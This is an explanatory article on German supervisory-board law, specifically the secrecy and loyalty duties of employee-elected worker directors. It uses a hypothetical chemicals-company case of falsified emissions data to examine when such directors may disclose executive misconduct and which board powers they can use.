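# Worker directors' duties of loyalty and secrecy, and what they may disclose about misconduct by company leaders

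## What a worker director is and whom the seat obliges them to serve

A worker director is a company board member elected or appointed by the employees to represent them. German law first gave employees such seats in 1922, and many European countries now have similar arrangements. Worker directors have access to the reports and debates through which the board oversees the company's executives, and they owe the company duties of loyalty and secrecy. These duties usually cause little trouble, but they become hard to follow when a director learns of misconduct by the company's leaders, because colleagues, a union, a regulator or the press may have good reason to want the information.

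Suppose a laboratory technician holds such a seat at a German chemicals company with 12,000 employees. At a board meeting, the head of internal audit mentions, while answering an unrelated question, that the chief executive had staff alter a year of solvent-fume readings from one plant before the company sent them to the regulator. The chair moves on to the next item. About 400 people work at that plant. The technician also sits on the works council, which employees elect to deal with management on workplace matters. The council meets in two days. What she may say there depends first on what her role on the board is and whose interests she must serve in it.

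### Two boards

A German stock corporation has two boards, and nobody may sit on both at once. The management board runs the business. The supervisory board appoints the managers for terms of up to five years, oversees them, and can dismiss them early for serious cause, such as a gross dereliction of duty. According to Frankfurt School's *OECD Factbook 2025 Corporate Governance in Germany*, the company's articles cannot transfer the power to appoint and dismiss managers to the shareholders' meeting.

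In other matters the supervisory board is weaker. It cannot take over management. Certain kinds of transaction need its consent, but if it refuses, the managers can ask the shareholders, who can approve the transaction with three quarters of the votes cast. However, the supervisory board represents the company, in and out of court, in disputes with the company's own executives. The technician therefore sits on the body responsible for dealing with what the chief executive did.

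The number of worker directors depends on the size of the workforce. Above 500 employees they hold a third of the seats, under the One-Third Participation Act of 2004. Above 2,000 they hold half, under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), which also fixes the minimum size of the board:

| Employees | Shareholder members | Worker directors | Union representatives among the worker directors |
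|---|---|---|---|
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 10,001 to 20,000 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| More than 20,000 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

The worker directors who do not come from a union must be employees with at least a year's service, and one of them must belong to the executive staff. The 2,000-employee rule also applies to private limited companies. The statute for that company form does not ordinarily require a supervisory board, but FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, lists the larger workforce as one of the exceptions. Coal and steel companies have their own older rules, and companies with directly political, charitable, scientific or journalistic aims are among those exempt from the 1976 Act.

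The shareholder half of the board has slightly more power than the worker half. Electing a chair requires the votes of two thirds of all members. If no candidate gets that many, the shareholder members choose the chair and the worker directors choose the vice-chair. If a vote ties and a second ballot on the same question also ties, the chair gets a second vote, which the vice-chair never does. A united shareholder side can therefore win any ordinary vote.

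The technician's company has a board of sixteen, and a motion to dismiss the chief executive needs eleven votes in the first ballot. If it falls short, a committee of four has a month to make a proposal, after which nine votes are enough. If the motion fails again, the chair can cast a second vote in a further ballot. The eight worker directors, voting together, need three shareholder members to join them in the first ballot or one in the second. Without any shareholder support, they cannot remove anybody. The chair's second vote applies only to decisions, though, and each member has the same right to know what the managers have reported to the board.

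Many companies above the threshold have no such board. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), the research foundation of Germany's trade union confederation, reported that in 2022 only 656 of the 1,084 non-exempt companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany had one. The rest had used gaps in the law or ignored it. Twenty years earlier, by the foundation's count, 767 companies had such a board.

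### The same duties on both sides of the table

The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* refers to the Stock Corporation Act for the supervisory board's rights and obligations, and contains no separate code of conduct for worker directors. Section 116 of the Stock Corporation Act applies the standard that section 93 sets for managers, with the necessary changes, to every member of the supervisory board, whoever elected them.

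The first part of the standard is care. Section 93 requires the diligence of a prudent manager. *Übersicht zu den Rechten und Pflichten des Aufsichtsrats nach dem Mitbestimmungsgesetz* (Gieseke and Sick, 2022), a table of board members' rights and duties, adapts this for supervisory board members to the diligence of a prudent and conscientious overseer. A member who makes a business decision with adequate information and reasonably believes that it serves the company breaches no duty, even if the decision turns out badly.

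The second part is loyalty, which requires the member to put the company's interest before their own and before that of any group. Leuchters and Gieseke (2023), in *Verschwiegenheit* ("secrecy"), a short guide for new board members, derive the duty of secrecy from the duty of loyalty. They add that its practical purpose is to protect the company from harm and let members speak openly to one another. Fleischer, writing on the liability of German managers, also classes confidentiality under loyalty, but he classes the duties to act lawfully and to monitor under care.

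In the technician's case, her duty of care gives her a reason to press for an investigation of the altered readings, while her duty of confidentiality limits whom she may involve in doing so. She owes both duties to the company, not to the chief executive, so keeping quiet in the boardroom to spare him embarrassment would not be loyal and might well breach her duty of care.

Nobody can give her binding instructions about any of this. Workforce delegates chose her, as is the default above 8,000 employees, but a workforce resolution telling her to report what she heard would have no legal force. Neither would a union's order to one of its own representatives on the board. Shareholder members have the same freedom, so a large investor may nominate them but cannot direct them. Gieseke and Sick describe the office as strictly personal, and the Stock Corporation Act forbids members to have others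 perform their tasks.

Voters who dislike what a worker director does can recall her, but three quarters of the eligible employees in her group must request it, and the delegates must then approve it by three quarters of the votes cast. A union can start the same procedure against a representative it proposed.

On 18 September 2024 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that board members who represent a town or city must also report to the municipal council. The ruling went against the prevailing view among legal writers, according to SZA's *Das Ende der Vertraulichkeit im kommunalen Aufsichtsrat?* (2025), a law firm's client briefing. Worker directors have no comparable duty to report to the people who elected them.

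Worker directors have the same duties as other board members, but they can remain employees or union officials. According to Gieseke and Sick, employees on the board have the same right as any other employee to take part in industrial action, under the constitution's guarantee of freedom of association. How far this right extends to someone who leads a strike is more contentious. In 2003 the German press argued over Frank Bsirske, head of the service workers' union Verdi, who had called a strike against Lufthansa while sitting on its supervisory board as a worker director.

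Much of the practical guidance for worker directors comes from the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, including both guides just cited. Leuchters and Gieseke tell their readers that every board member must serve the interest of the company, even though one would expect the foundation to favour readings of the law that leave worker directors room to speak.

### Two readings of the company interest

The Stock Corporation Act does not define the company's interest, and German lawyers disagree about what it is. On the pluralist reading, the usual one in Germany, it includes the interests of the groups that make up the company, employees as well as shareholders. The board has to weigh these interests against one another, and none automatically takes priority. On the shareholder-centred reading, the company's interest is ultimately the long-run value of the shareholders' investment. On this view, a board should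 treat employees well because neglecting them costs money and labour law requires it, but their welfare is not a separate aim.

The argument for putting shareholders first rests on viewing the company as a network of contracts. Employees, lenders and suppliers have bargained for fixed sums. Shareholders receive whatever is left, so they carry more of the risk, and a board that looks after the remainder will normally have paid everybody else first. Supporters of this view also worry that managers become less accountable if they may appeal to any group's interest, because they can then defend nearly any decision. Pluralists can reply that employees also carry risks that no contract covers, such as harm to their health or having skills that are worth little elsewhere. They can add that it would be odd for a legislature to give employees half the seats by statute and then bind those members to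 a company interest that excludes the people who elected them.

The choice matters for disclosure because information counts as secret only if the company has an objective interest in keeping it secret. Leuchters and Gieseke, who take the pluralist view, conclude that worker directors must consider the workforce's interest in receiving a piece of information when they judge whether it is secret. They write that this interest can outweigh the interests of other groups in a particular case.

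The two readings often lead to the same conclusion. If the chief executive had been stealing from the company, shareholders and employees would both want the board to stop it and recover the money, and neither group would gain much from an early leak. The case of the altered fume measurements is harder because the deception saved money. Disclosure might bring a fine, a costly refit and a fall in the share price. A shareholder-centred director would mainly weigh those losses against the larger ones likely to follow if the deception came out later. A pluralist would also give weight to the fact that 400 people are breathing air they wrongly believe to be safe, whatever the effect of disclosure on the share price.

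Even so, the pluralist reading gives the technician less freedom than it may seem to. The standard is objective, so her sympathy with the plant does not settle the matter. Employees' interests also conflict with one another, since the other 11,600 employees may depend on customers who would leave after a scandal. Leuchters and Gieseke mention only shareholders and employees. German company lawyers also disagree about whether the plant's neighbours, or the public at large, have any claim of their own within the company interest.

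### The works council is a separate body

The technician's seat on the works council gives her no extra freedom as a board member, even though the same colleagues may have elected her to both roles. Under the *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, employees may elect a council in any establishment, meaning a plant or office, where at least five permanent staff have the vote. A company with many sites can therefore have many councils, but it has only one supervisory board.

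Hensche (1975) distinguished the works council, a party facing the employer, from the supervisory board, an organ of the company. The council consists only of employee representatives and has its own rights to information and co-decision under labour law, while the board belongs mainly to company law. The council and the employer must cooperate in mutual trust for the good of the employees and the establishment. A board member must serve the interest of the whole company, which may include closing the establishment.

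Hensche doubted that separating the two levels was wise and asked whether the law should treat them as one, with all the legal consequences, but the law has kept them apart. Leuchters and Gieseke find that duties collide above all when a board member also belongs to the works council, and they advise such members to always be sure which role they are in. The technician heard about the readings as a member of the supervisory board, so her duty of secrecy as a board member still applies in the council meeting.

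### From 1920 to 2002

*Verschwiegenheitspflicht* (Köstler, 2010), another guide from the union foundation, traces the separation to the Works Councils Act of February 1920, which gave councils rights to information and, to balance them, a duty of silence. Under that Act and a further law of 1922, council members joined supervisory boards, the first time that employees had sat on an organ of a German company. They were subject to the same rules as other board members unless the 1920 Act provided otherwise.

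Every worker director was then also a works councillor, so the question soon arose whether they could report back on the board's discussions. In 1930 the Reich Labour Court considered the dismissal of a worker director who had done so. The court laid down no general ban, and took the view that how far the discussions had to be kept from the workforce, or from the works council in particular, depended on the individual case.

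The Nazi government ended the arrangement in 1934. Employees regained seats after the war, but at first the source of their secrecy duty depended on the industry. In coal and steel, where a 1951 law gave them half the board, the Stock Corporation Act of 1937 applied. Elsewhere, the Works Constitution Act of 1952 gave them a third of the seats and placed them under the secrecy duty of works councils, though Köstler thinks this made no substantive difference. Sections 93 and 116 of the Stock Corporation Act of 1965 replaced both arrangements with a single secrecy rule for all members of compulsory supervisory boards, whether they represented shareholders or employees. The 1976 Act extended half-and-half boards beyond coal and steel and kept that rule unchanged. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the new boards in 1979.

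In 2002 Parliament changed the wording again, adding a sentence to section 116 that binds members to secrecy "in particular" about confidential reports and confidential deliberations. The year before, a government commission on corporate governance had recommended that boards receive better information and argued that this required firmer action against leaks. Köstler calls the addition superfluous and confusing because it implies that some reports are not confidential but doesn't help members tell which. He was writing for worker directors and had reason to play the change down, but the government's explanatory memorandum supports his main point. It kept to the principle that the need for secrecy is an objective matter and does not depend on how anyone classifies the information.

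## Deciding whether a piece of information is secret

The duty of secrecy covers only part of what a supervisory board hears, and each member must work out which part. Sections 93 and 116 of the Stock Corporation Act cover company secrets, in particular trade and business secrets, as well as confidential information and, since 2002, confidential reports and deliberations. The Act does not define any of these terms. German lawyers usually apply an objective test, under which a fact is secret if it is not generally known and disclosing it would appreciably harm the company.

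### The objective test

Köstler's definition of facts includes plans, manufacturing processes and even opinions, such as a manager's view of the company's finances. A fact need only be relatively unknown to be secret, so sixteen board members, the managers and their assistants can all know it, as long as the group is closed. It stops being secret once a newspaper has reported it as fact, the company has announced it, or anybody could easily find it out. German lawyers used to disagree about whether directors had to keep executives' pay secret, but disclosure laws of 2005 and 2009 largely settled the question.

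A leak can also end a fact's secrecy. One company sued to silence a worker director who had already spoken about a fact at several staff meetings, and the Regional Court in Stuttgart objected that the fact was no longer relatively unknown. A rumour in the press does not end secrecy, because a director who confirms it gives readers new information.

The harm from disclosure must be more than minor. Lost contracts and copied processes plainly qualify. Many writers add damage to the company's reputation or to its partners' trust. Köstler rightly urges caution about this, because almost any unwelcome news hurts a company's reputation, so a generous reading would make nearly everything secret. In 2006, the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart took a much broader view, which covers information whose disclosure may disadvantage the company, even if the information is no longer secret. Köstler thinks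 the court went too far, and suggests that this view would let the management board decide what is secret.

Writers differ on what "confidential information" covers beyond secrets. Some use the term for facts that are already known but that the company has an objective interest in keeping out of open discussion. Others mean personal matters and internal incidents reported to the supervisory board. Köstler applies the same objective test in either case. The distinction between secrets and confidential information matters mainly in criminal law, because the offence in the Stock Corporation Act covers only the company's secrets.

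The member must also have learned the fact through their position on the board. Leuchters and Gieseke require only a connection with that position, so it makes no difference that the technician heard about the solvent-fume readings in an aside answering someone else's question. If a colleague in the laboratory had told her about them over lunch, her duty as a board member would not have applied, although her employment contract imposes its own obligations. If she had heard about them from both sources, she might have trouble showing which version she had passed on.

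Information is also secret only if the company wants it kept secret. The management board can waive secrecy for business matters, expressly or by established practice, and does so whenever it announces something at a press conference. Managers can therefore release a director from silence, but they cannot require silence about information that fails the test for secrecy. The supervisory board decides when to disclose matters that belong to it alone, such as appointing or removing a manager, unless the rules on inside information require a listed company to announce the news immediately. An inquiry into the chief executive's conduct seems to be one of these matters. If so, the technician needs the supervisory board's permission to speak about it, not the chief executive's.

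The duty of secrecy continues after a member leaves the board, for as long as the fact remains unknown and harmful to reveal, so a director who resigns in protest is no freer to talk than one who stays. Departing members may also have to hand back their board documents, under a type of procedural rule that the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil and criminal cases, accepted in 2008. Köstler rejects the ruling because former members can face liability claims for another five years and should be able to keep their papers for that long.

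### Why a stamp cannot settle the matter

Companies have tried to decide in advance what is secret by stamping papers, passing a board resolution or adding a clause to the articles of association. The leading judgment on such attempts is the Federal Court of Justice's Bayer decision of 5 June 1975, which concerned secrecy provisions in the rules of procedure of Bayer's supervisory board. The court held that neither such rules nor the articles can make the statutory duty of secrecy stricter or looser.

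A German company's articles may depart from the Stock Corporation Act only where the Act expressly permits it, and the Act's provisions on secrecy contain no such permission. If the shareholders cannot widen the duty of secrecy through the articles, a supervisory board can hardly do so by resolution. Each member is also personally responsible for judging what to keep secret. If a majority could widen the duty, it could silence the minority on any subject, and the worker directors on a German board can always be outvoted.

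A company may still issue guidelines that explain the law. Köstler is wary even of these, since narrow wording can leave members too little room for their own judgement. He also objects to rules that make members consult the chair before passing anything on. Such a rule would be particularly awkward for the technician, because the chair heard the remark about the readings and moved on to the next item.

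A confidentiality label counts as evidence that information is secret, but how much weight it carries is disputed. In the Bayer judgment, the court described a label as an important indication that a matter needs confidential treatment. A member may not disregard it without careful examination and, where necessary, expert advice. Leuchters and Gieseke similarly argue that a label is permissible and can help with classification, and that a member who disagrees with it must check their own view more strictly than usual.

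In 2002 the government aimed for something firmer. The explanatory memorandum to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur weiteren Reform des Aktien- und Bilanzrechts* (2002), a bill whose declared purpose was better transparency rules, kept to the objective view of secrecy. As Köstler quotes it, the memorandum adds that if the source of the information, meaning the management board or the supervisory board itself, expressly calls it confidential, an objective need for secrecy is presumed. If either board classes information as not confidential, that assessment is also presumed correct.

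Seibert, the justice ministry official responsible for the reform, wrote that this merely spelled out a presumption the court had already developed in 1975. Köstler replied that the court spoke of an indication, which is weaker. In a close case, a presumption would mean that a director who had disclosed a stamped paper would lose unless there were good grounds for thinking the stamp wrong. If the stamp is only an indication, the judge weighs it with everything else and can disregard it when the company cannot explain what harm it feared.

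Köstler's argument seems stronger. The presumption appears nowhere in the Act, and a memorandum has no legal force. Secrecy restricts freedom of expression, a constitutional right, so a tighter restriction ought to be in the statute itself. The drafting history also suggests that Parliament did not intend to create a stricter class of secrets. An earlier ministry text, BMJ's *Entwurf Reform des Aktien- und Bilanzrechts*, would have bound members to "special secrecy" about confidential reports and the content of confidential deliberations. The enacted sentence uses "in particular" instead. Still, a worker director would be unwise to rely on these arguments without advice, since a judge may well consult the memorandum.

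Nobody labelled the audit head's remark about the fume readings, but that does not mean anyone decided the information could circulate freely. The reverse presumption therefore does not help the technician, and she has to apply the objective test herself.

### Votes, remarks and the case for speaking

In the Bayer judgment, the court considered other board members' votes, their positions, and personal remarks evidently meant only for those present to be confidential by their nature, as a general rule. It reasoned that if any member could take the whole discussion straight to the public, the others would stop speaking frankly and making up their minds freely, which would harm the company. It concluded that the duty of secrecy covers such matters to the widest extent.

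A later ruling by the same court fits badly with that reasoning. In 1997 the court considered whether shareholders of a private limited company could demand the minutes of its supervisory board. It said that treating unhindered discussion as the purpose of the secrecy duty was mistaken from the outset. The court accepted that members may well speak more openly when nobody reports back to the group that sent them, but it saw this as a side effect that the legislature did not directly aim for. If that is right, a worker director who repeats a colleague's harmless remark has done less wrong than the Bayer judgment suggests.

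Relying heavily on the 1997 ruling would be risky, though, because it dealt with owners' rights in a different kind of company. In a stock corporation, even the shareholders usually learn nothing about the supervisory board's discussions. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss II ZB 28/12* (2013), an order by the Federal Court of Justice on questions at shareholders' meetings, generally allows the management board to refuse questions about the supervisory board's confidential proceedings.

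In the Bayer judgment, the court also made a point that helps worker directors: the company's own interest may require discussing a board matter outside the board, either in a closed circle or in public. The court's examples are clearing up misunderstandings, countering rumours, avoiding unrest, and improving the company's internal and external relations and image. The court said no rigid rule can determine when such discussion is necessary, citing the Reich Labour Court's case-by-case approach of 1930.

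Who may make that decision is contested. According to the 2002 memorandum, public relations are not the task of an individual member or of the supervisory board as a whole. Köstler disagrees, and the memorandum's view is hard to reconcile with the court's words, which concerned what a board member might do. Still, every example in the court's passage is a case where talking benefits the company. The passage therefore gives the technician little support while nobody suspects anything, but if staff at her plant were already spreading wild rumours about poisoned air, she could argue that an accurate statement would do less damage.

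### Whether unlawful conduct can be a secret

Neither section 93 nor section 116 contains an exception for unlawful conduct. The Bayer dispute was about company rules, so the court did not need to decide whether a company can have a protected interest in hiding an offence. German lawyers have debated this question more fully in relation to trade secrets.

Brockhaus (2023), in *Geheimnisschutz und Transparenz*, a study of whistleblowing and criminal law, argues that the law does not protect "illegal" business secrets, because nobody has a legitimate interest in keeping them. The Trade Secrets Act, in force since April 2019, includes such an interest in its definition of a trade secret. He also argues that it would be contradictory for the law to forbid an act and then punish people for revealing it. He finds no duty in labour law for employees to conceal breaches of the law or to stand by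 their employer in wrongdoing. Brockhaus (2020), in *Das Geschäftsgeheimnisgesetz*, had already argued that the criminal provision replaced by the 2019 Act did not protect illegal secrets.

According to Köstler's guide, works councillors must keep an employer's secret only if the employer's interest in secrecy is legal and legitimate. Köstler does not extend this limit to supervisory boards, but it plausibly applies there too, because both duties depend on an objective interest in secrecy. It would be odd if an employer's wish to hide a crime could bind supervisory board members to secrecy when it cannot bind works councillors.

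Those who think that unlawful conduct can be secret argue that exposing it may bring fines, cancelled contracts and redundancies, which mostly harm people who had no part in the offence. They also point out that the Trade Secrets Act has a special exception, subject to conditions, for people who uncover unlawful acts or other misconduct, which would seem unnecessary if an unlawful act could never be a trade secret. The usual answer is that the exception is still needed where the misconduct breaks no law, or where the evidence of an offence also contains genuine secrets, such as a recipe. Another worry is that, if unlawful conduct could not be secret, a person who sold proof of a firm's tax fraud to a competitor would escape punishment for betraying a secret. Brockhaus disputes that this would leave any real gap in the law.

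Relying on harm alone is a problem because more serious offences then get more protection. A fraud that could ruin the company would be highly secret, while a minor breach of the packaging rules would not be secret at all because it would embarrass nobody. This approach also fits poorly with the rest of company law, under which German managers must keep the company within the law even when a breach would be profitable. If the company has no legitimate interest in the profits of a breach, it is hard to see why it should have one in avoiding the fine.

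Even so, the argument against secrecy only partly applies to a supervisory board. It is strongest for the unlawful act itself, but much of what a director knows concerns other matters, such as who raised the suspicion, what the lawyers advised and which colleague wanted to wait. The Bayer rule on remarks and votes covers much of this, whether or not the offence itself is secret. Leuchters and Gieseke, who write for worker directors, mention that the duty of secrecy may apply even towards the management board when the supervisory board wants to discuss possible misconduct by one of the managers. This implies that such a suspicion can be confidential.

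There are several positions in between. One makes secrecy depend on who receives the information, as German law on state secrets does in one rule. Facts that violate the free democratic basic order are not state secrets, yet anyone who betrays them to a foreign power still commits an offence. Applied to companies, this would mean that an offence remains confidential towards competitors and curious outsiders, but not towards an authority with the power to stop it. Another position makes secrecy depend on time. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping an offence quiet for a few weeks while it secures the evidence, ends the practice and prepares to report itself, but loses that interest if its leaders use the time to cover the offence up. A third position disregards harm that is simply a lawful consequence of the offence, such as a fine, but counts other harm from disclosure, such as the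 exposure of an innocent employee's name.

Who the victim is also matters. If a manager has stolen from the company, it may reasonably delay publicity so that it can recover the money first. It has no such claim to delay publicity about the altered readings, because they deceived its employees and the regulator.

These middle positions fit the objective test better than a simple yes or no, because harm and interest both depend on who learns the fact and when. The Bayer judgment already distinguishes between a closed circle and the public. On this approach, the company has no protected interest in permanently keeping the true readings from the regulator, but it does have one in a prompt and orderly inquiry, and the technician would find it hard to justify telling the press on the day of the meeting. A lawyer for the company could still defend the wider view that the whole affair remains secret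 unless the law specifically permits disclosure. A careful director therefore treats the matter as secret until someone competent advises otherwise.

The technician also has only a suspicion, based on one remark from the head of internal audit. She does not know how large the alterations were, or whether the chief executive would describe them as the correction of a faulty instrument. The law on state secrets expressly provides that a person who wrongly believes a secret to be illegal can still be punished, for instance if the mistake was blameworthy. Brockhaus would repeal that provision. Company law has no equivalent, but the labour courts have been strict about careless talk. Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH (1974), keeps a headnote of a German Federal Labour Court ruling from that year, under which a worker director who passes on what they learned on the board must report it accurately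 and completely. The director may not voice unfounded concerns that could disturb the peace at work or damage the company's reputation.

### Four facts

Suppose the technician's board papers for the next meeting show that the management board plans to close a plant in eighteen months. The plan is secret because few people know about it and early disclosure could drive away customers and weaken the company in negotiations over a sale of the site. On the pluralist reading of the company interest, the employees' interest in hearing about the plan also counts. Early notice would let them look for other jobs, but it could also hurt the company, which needs them to keep the plant running until it closes. Labour law separately requires managers to inform the works council and the economic committee. Those bodies have secrecy duties too, so the plan may remain secret from outsiders after they have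 heard it. An announcement to the whole workforce would end the secrecy.

Suppose the papers reveal that the head of sales paid a foreign official a €200,000 bribe to win a contract. On Brockhaus's reasoning, the payment is not a protected secret, but it plainly is one if harm to the company is the only test, since the company could lose the contract and face prosecution. The file will also contain information that deserves protection in its own right, including the price the company quoted, the customer's technical specifications, the names of staff who turn out to be innocent, and what the other directors said when they heard. So even a director who is convinced that the bribe is not a secret cannot hand over the whole file.

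Köstler points out that the Bayer judgment mentions only the votes of other members, and infers that board members may disclose how they voted themselves unless the subject of the vote is secret. He also doubts that publishing the result of a vote could harm a company, and sees no objection to several worker directors making a joint statement. He reports that many other writers cite the same judgment to argue that the subject, course and result of a meeting must be kept strictly secret.

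Köstler's reading is persuasive when a single member reveals their own vote, but it is harder to apply when a group does. In the technician's company, a motion to dismiss the chief executive needs nine of the sixteen votes in the second ballot. Suppose it fails, and all eight worker directors then announce that they voted for it. Anyone can work out that no shareholder member did. Although each worker director disclosed only their own vote, together they have revealed how the shareholder members voted, which under the Bayer judgment they must normally keep confidential. The existence of the motion may be secret too, since news of a failed attempt to remove a chief executive could seriously damage a company. On a routine matter, such as the purchase of a warehouse that the company has already announced, a worker director can safely say "I voted against it".

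The last case is an order that breaks no rule but frightens the people who know about it. The chief executive tells the plant to postpone the inspection of a pressure vessel until the quarter has ended. The legal deadline is three months away, and the plant's engineers have advised in writing against waiting. The argument that nobody may legitimately hide an offence does not apply, because there is no offence. The ordinary test does apply, and it favours secrecy because outsiders do not know about the order and disclosure could alarm customers and insurers. A pluralist would weigh the danger to the plant's workers against these reasons. In an extreme case the danger may outweigh them, but the director would have to defend that judgement without being able to point to a breach of law.

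The line between unlawful and merely alarming conduct is also not firm. Managers owe the company the care of a prudent manager, and one who dismissed the engineers' warning without reading it could be in breach of that duty even though no safety rule forbade the delay. The breach would give the supervisory board a reason to intervene. It would be a weaker justification for the director to speak outside the company, because the duty of care protects the company, which may have good reasons to deal with its manager in private. If the deadline passes and the vessel is still uninspected, the delay also becomes unlawful towards the public, and the director must reassess the matter.

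## Raising the alarm inside the board

The technician may tell the other fifteen members of the supervisory board everything she heard about the altered readings. Köstler reports general agreement that board members have no duty of secrecy towards one another, because the duty applies only towards people outside both boards. This holds even if a document is stamped confidential or only some members have seen it.

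The technician could first raise her concern with the employee bench, meaning all eight worker directors. Worker directors often meet to prepare for a board meeting. Köstler (2010), in *Rechtsleitfaden für Aufsichtsratsmitglieder nach dem Drittelbeteiligungsgesetz 2004*, a legal introduction for boards on which employees hold a third of the seats, answers past criticism that these meetings split the board into factions. He argues that they cannot bind anyone's vote and that shareholder members hold them too. However, works councillors and union officials sometimes join, and the duty of secrecy applies towards those who have no seat on the board, so the technician should check who is present before she mentions the chief executive.

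Members of the supervisory board can usually be just as open with the managers, who know most of the company's secrets anyway. However, Köstler accepts that an exception may be necessary where a matter affects a board member personally, and Leuchters and Gieseke allow one for suspected misconduct by a manager. Otherwise, a chief executive who hears of the suspicion early could delete data or coach the staff who altered it. The exception also fits the supervisory board's role of representing the company in disputes with its managers, since parties to a dispute don't normally show each other their preparations.

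It is less clear whether the technician must keep the matter from the whole management board or only from the suspect. A finance director who had no part in the deception could help secure the files, but managers run the company jointly and talk every day, so the suspect might find out. She would do better to leave that choice to the supervisory board than to confide in a manager she trusts. Managers commonly sit in on supervisory board meetings, so she should first ask for a session without them.

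### What one member can do alone

The Stock Corporation Act gives some powers to each member and others only to the board as a whole:

| Step | Section of the Act | Who can take it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a report from the managers to the whole board | 90 | One member |
| Demand a meeting, and call it if the chair refuses | 110 | One member |
| Question the auditor at a meeting the auditor attends | 109, 171 | One member |
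| Put an objection on record | 107 | One member |
| Inspect the books or appoint an outside expert | 111 | Majority of votes cast |
| Dismiss a manager | 84 | Two thirds of all members, or a majority of all members in a later ballot |
| Bring a claim against a manager | 112 | Majority of votes cast |

The managers must report to the supervisory board on business and finances at least once a quarter. Between those reports, any board member can demand one on a particular matter, but the managers deliver it to the board, not to the member who asked. Every member has the right to read it. The Act requires reports to be conscientious and faithful, so a chief executive who answered the technician's question with the altered figures would commit a further breach. A court can fine managers who refuse to report.

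The demand goes to the management board, so the chief executive will learn of it. Köstler quotes the company lawyer Lutter, who compared this kind of oversight to making a prisoner supply the ropes that will bind him. The technician could disguise her interest by asking for every plant's emissions records, with the original instrument data, but a chief executive who had falsified one set would probably still guess why she was asking. If the supervisory board is likely to agree to secure the data first, she should wait for that before making the demand.

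**Meetings.** Any member can ask the chair to call a meeting, giving the purpose and reasons. The chair must call it without undue delay, and it must take place within two weeks of the invitation. If the chair refuses, the member can call the meeting herself, setting out the circumstances and an agenda. This right matters to the technician because the chair has already passed over the audit head's remark.

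She needs to draft the agenda carefully. According to Köstler, the invitation must state what the board will decide, since members can only prepare for a decision they know about and a resolution on an unannounced subject may be invalid. He adds that vague agendas are common. An item called "environmental matters" might allow a discussion but not a vote to hire an investigator. "Appointment of an expert to examine the emissions data" would allow the vote without accusing anybody.

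A chair who wants to avoid a discussion may propose voting on the matter by email. A single objection can stop a vote outside a meeting, unless the articles or the board's own rules provide otherwise.

The supervisory board commissions the outside audit, and the auditor attends the full board's or a committee's meeting on the annual accounts. When the auditor attends as an expert, the managers must stay out unless the board or committee considers their presence necessary. The technician may therefore be able to question the auditor without the chief executive present.

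Auditors check a company's accounts and not its air quality, so she should ask whether the company has set money aside for a refit or a fine. She should also ask whether the auditor came across any serious breach of the law by a manager, which German auditors must include in their report. She can ask these questions herself, but only the board can commission extra audit work.

**The minutes.** The minutes, which the chair signs, must record the resolutions and the essential content of the discussion, and every member can demand a copy. The technician should ask for an entry stating that she called for an investigation, why, and how she voted. If the chair leaves it out, the technician can send all members a written correction. Although the entry won't stop the chief executive, it will make it harder to argue later that the board knew nothing, and it may protect her if the company suffers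 a loss.

### What needs a majority

Section 111 allows the supervisory board to inspect the company's books, records and property. The board can assign an inspection to individual members or hire experts. No member can carry one out on her own initiative, so the technician's seat doesn't entitle her to enter the plant's control room and copy the instrument logs. If her laboratory job already gives her access to some of the data, she has that access as an employee, within the limits of that job.

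In listed companies and certain others of public importance, each member of the audit committee can obtain information, through the committee chair, directly from the heads of the departments the committee deals with, such as internal audit. A worker director on that committee could use this right to ask the audit head what happened at the plant. The chair must share the answer with the whole committee, and the management board must also be informed without undue delay. The right is useful for testing a rumour, but it works badly when the chief executive is the suspect, because the chief executive would learn of the request.

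Deliberately sending a regulator false readings would very probably count as serious cause for dismissing a manager, but the board would want proof first. The full board must vote on the dismissal, because the Act does not let it delegate that decision to a committee. The dismissal takes effect immediately and stands until a court finally rules it ineffective. The manager may still be able to claim his salary, because his employment contract is a separate matter.

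### Ten votes against ten

Suppose the same suspicion arises in a larger company with a 20-seat board. All ten worker directors want an outside expert to investigate, and all ten shareholder members, including the chair, refuse.

Under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees*, an ordinary resolution needs a majority of the votes cast, so a tie is enough to block an investigation. The chair's second vote would matter only if the shareholder side wanted to pass a resolution, such as one declaring the matter closed.

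Small changes in the shareholder members' behaviour would have different effects on a motion to investigate and a motion to dismiss:

| Motion | Votes needed | Ten against ten | One shareholder member abstains | One shareholder member votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint an expert | More in favour than against | Fails | Passes, 10 to 9 | Passes, 11 to 9 |
| Dismiss the chief executive, first ballot | 14 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
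| Dismiss the chief executive, second ballot | 11 | Fails | Fails | Passes, 11 to 9 |

The worker directors should seek the investigation before the dismissal, because a shareholder member who would never vote against the chief executive may still be unwilling to vote against an investigation. If that member abstains, the investigation can pass, since an abstention does not count as a vote cast. An abstention does not help the dismissal pass, because that requires the votes of a fixed number of members.

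The shareholder members cannot block the motion by staying away, either. Half of the full membership is a quorum, so ten worker directors meeting alone could appoint the expert. To stop them, the shareholder members have to vote against it, in person or in writing, and the minutes will then show that the board considered the suspicion and refused to examine it.

### The duty to examine claims

There are limits to what a board majority may refuse. The leading case is the Federal Court of Justice's ARAG/Garmenbeck judgment of 21 April 1997, which concerned the legal-expenses insurer ARAG and Garmenbeck, a letterbox company. Garmenbeck borrowed money at interest rates far above the market and lent it at rates below the market, so it could only cover its losses by attracting ever more money. An ARAG subsidiary had borrowed from banks to lend to Garmenbeck, and when Garmenbeck collapsed in early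 1990, ARAG had to repay the banks because it had backed the bank loans. A guarantee meant to secure the deal was not in place when Garmenbeck got access to the money.

Some members of ARAG's supervisory board put the loss at more than 80 million marks and wanted the company to claim damages from the chief executive. The board refused in 1992 and again in 1993. The dissenting members asked the courts to declare both resolutions void.

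The company argued that they had no standing to sue, since the refusals had not interfered with their own rights as members. The court disagreed. Members share responsibility for the lawfulness of the board's resolutions, so each has a right to work towards lawful ones. A member who cannot achieve this in discussion may go to court, so even a single worker director who is outvoted can sue.

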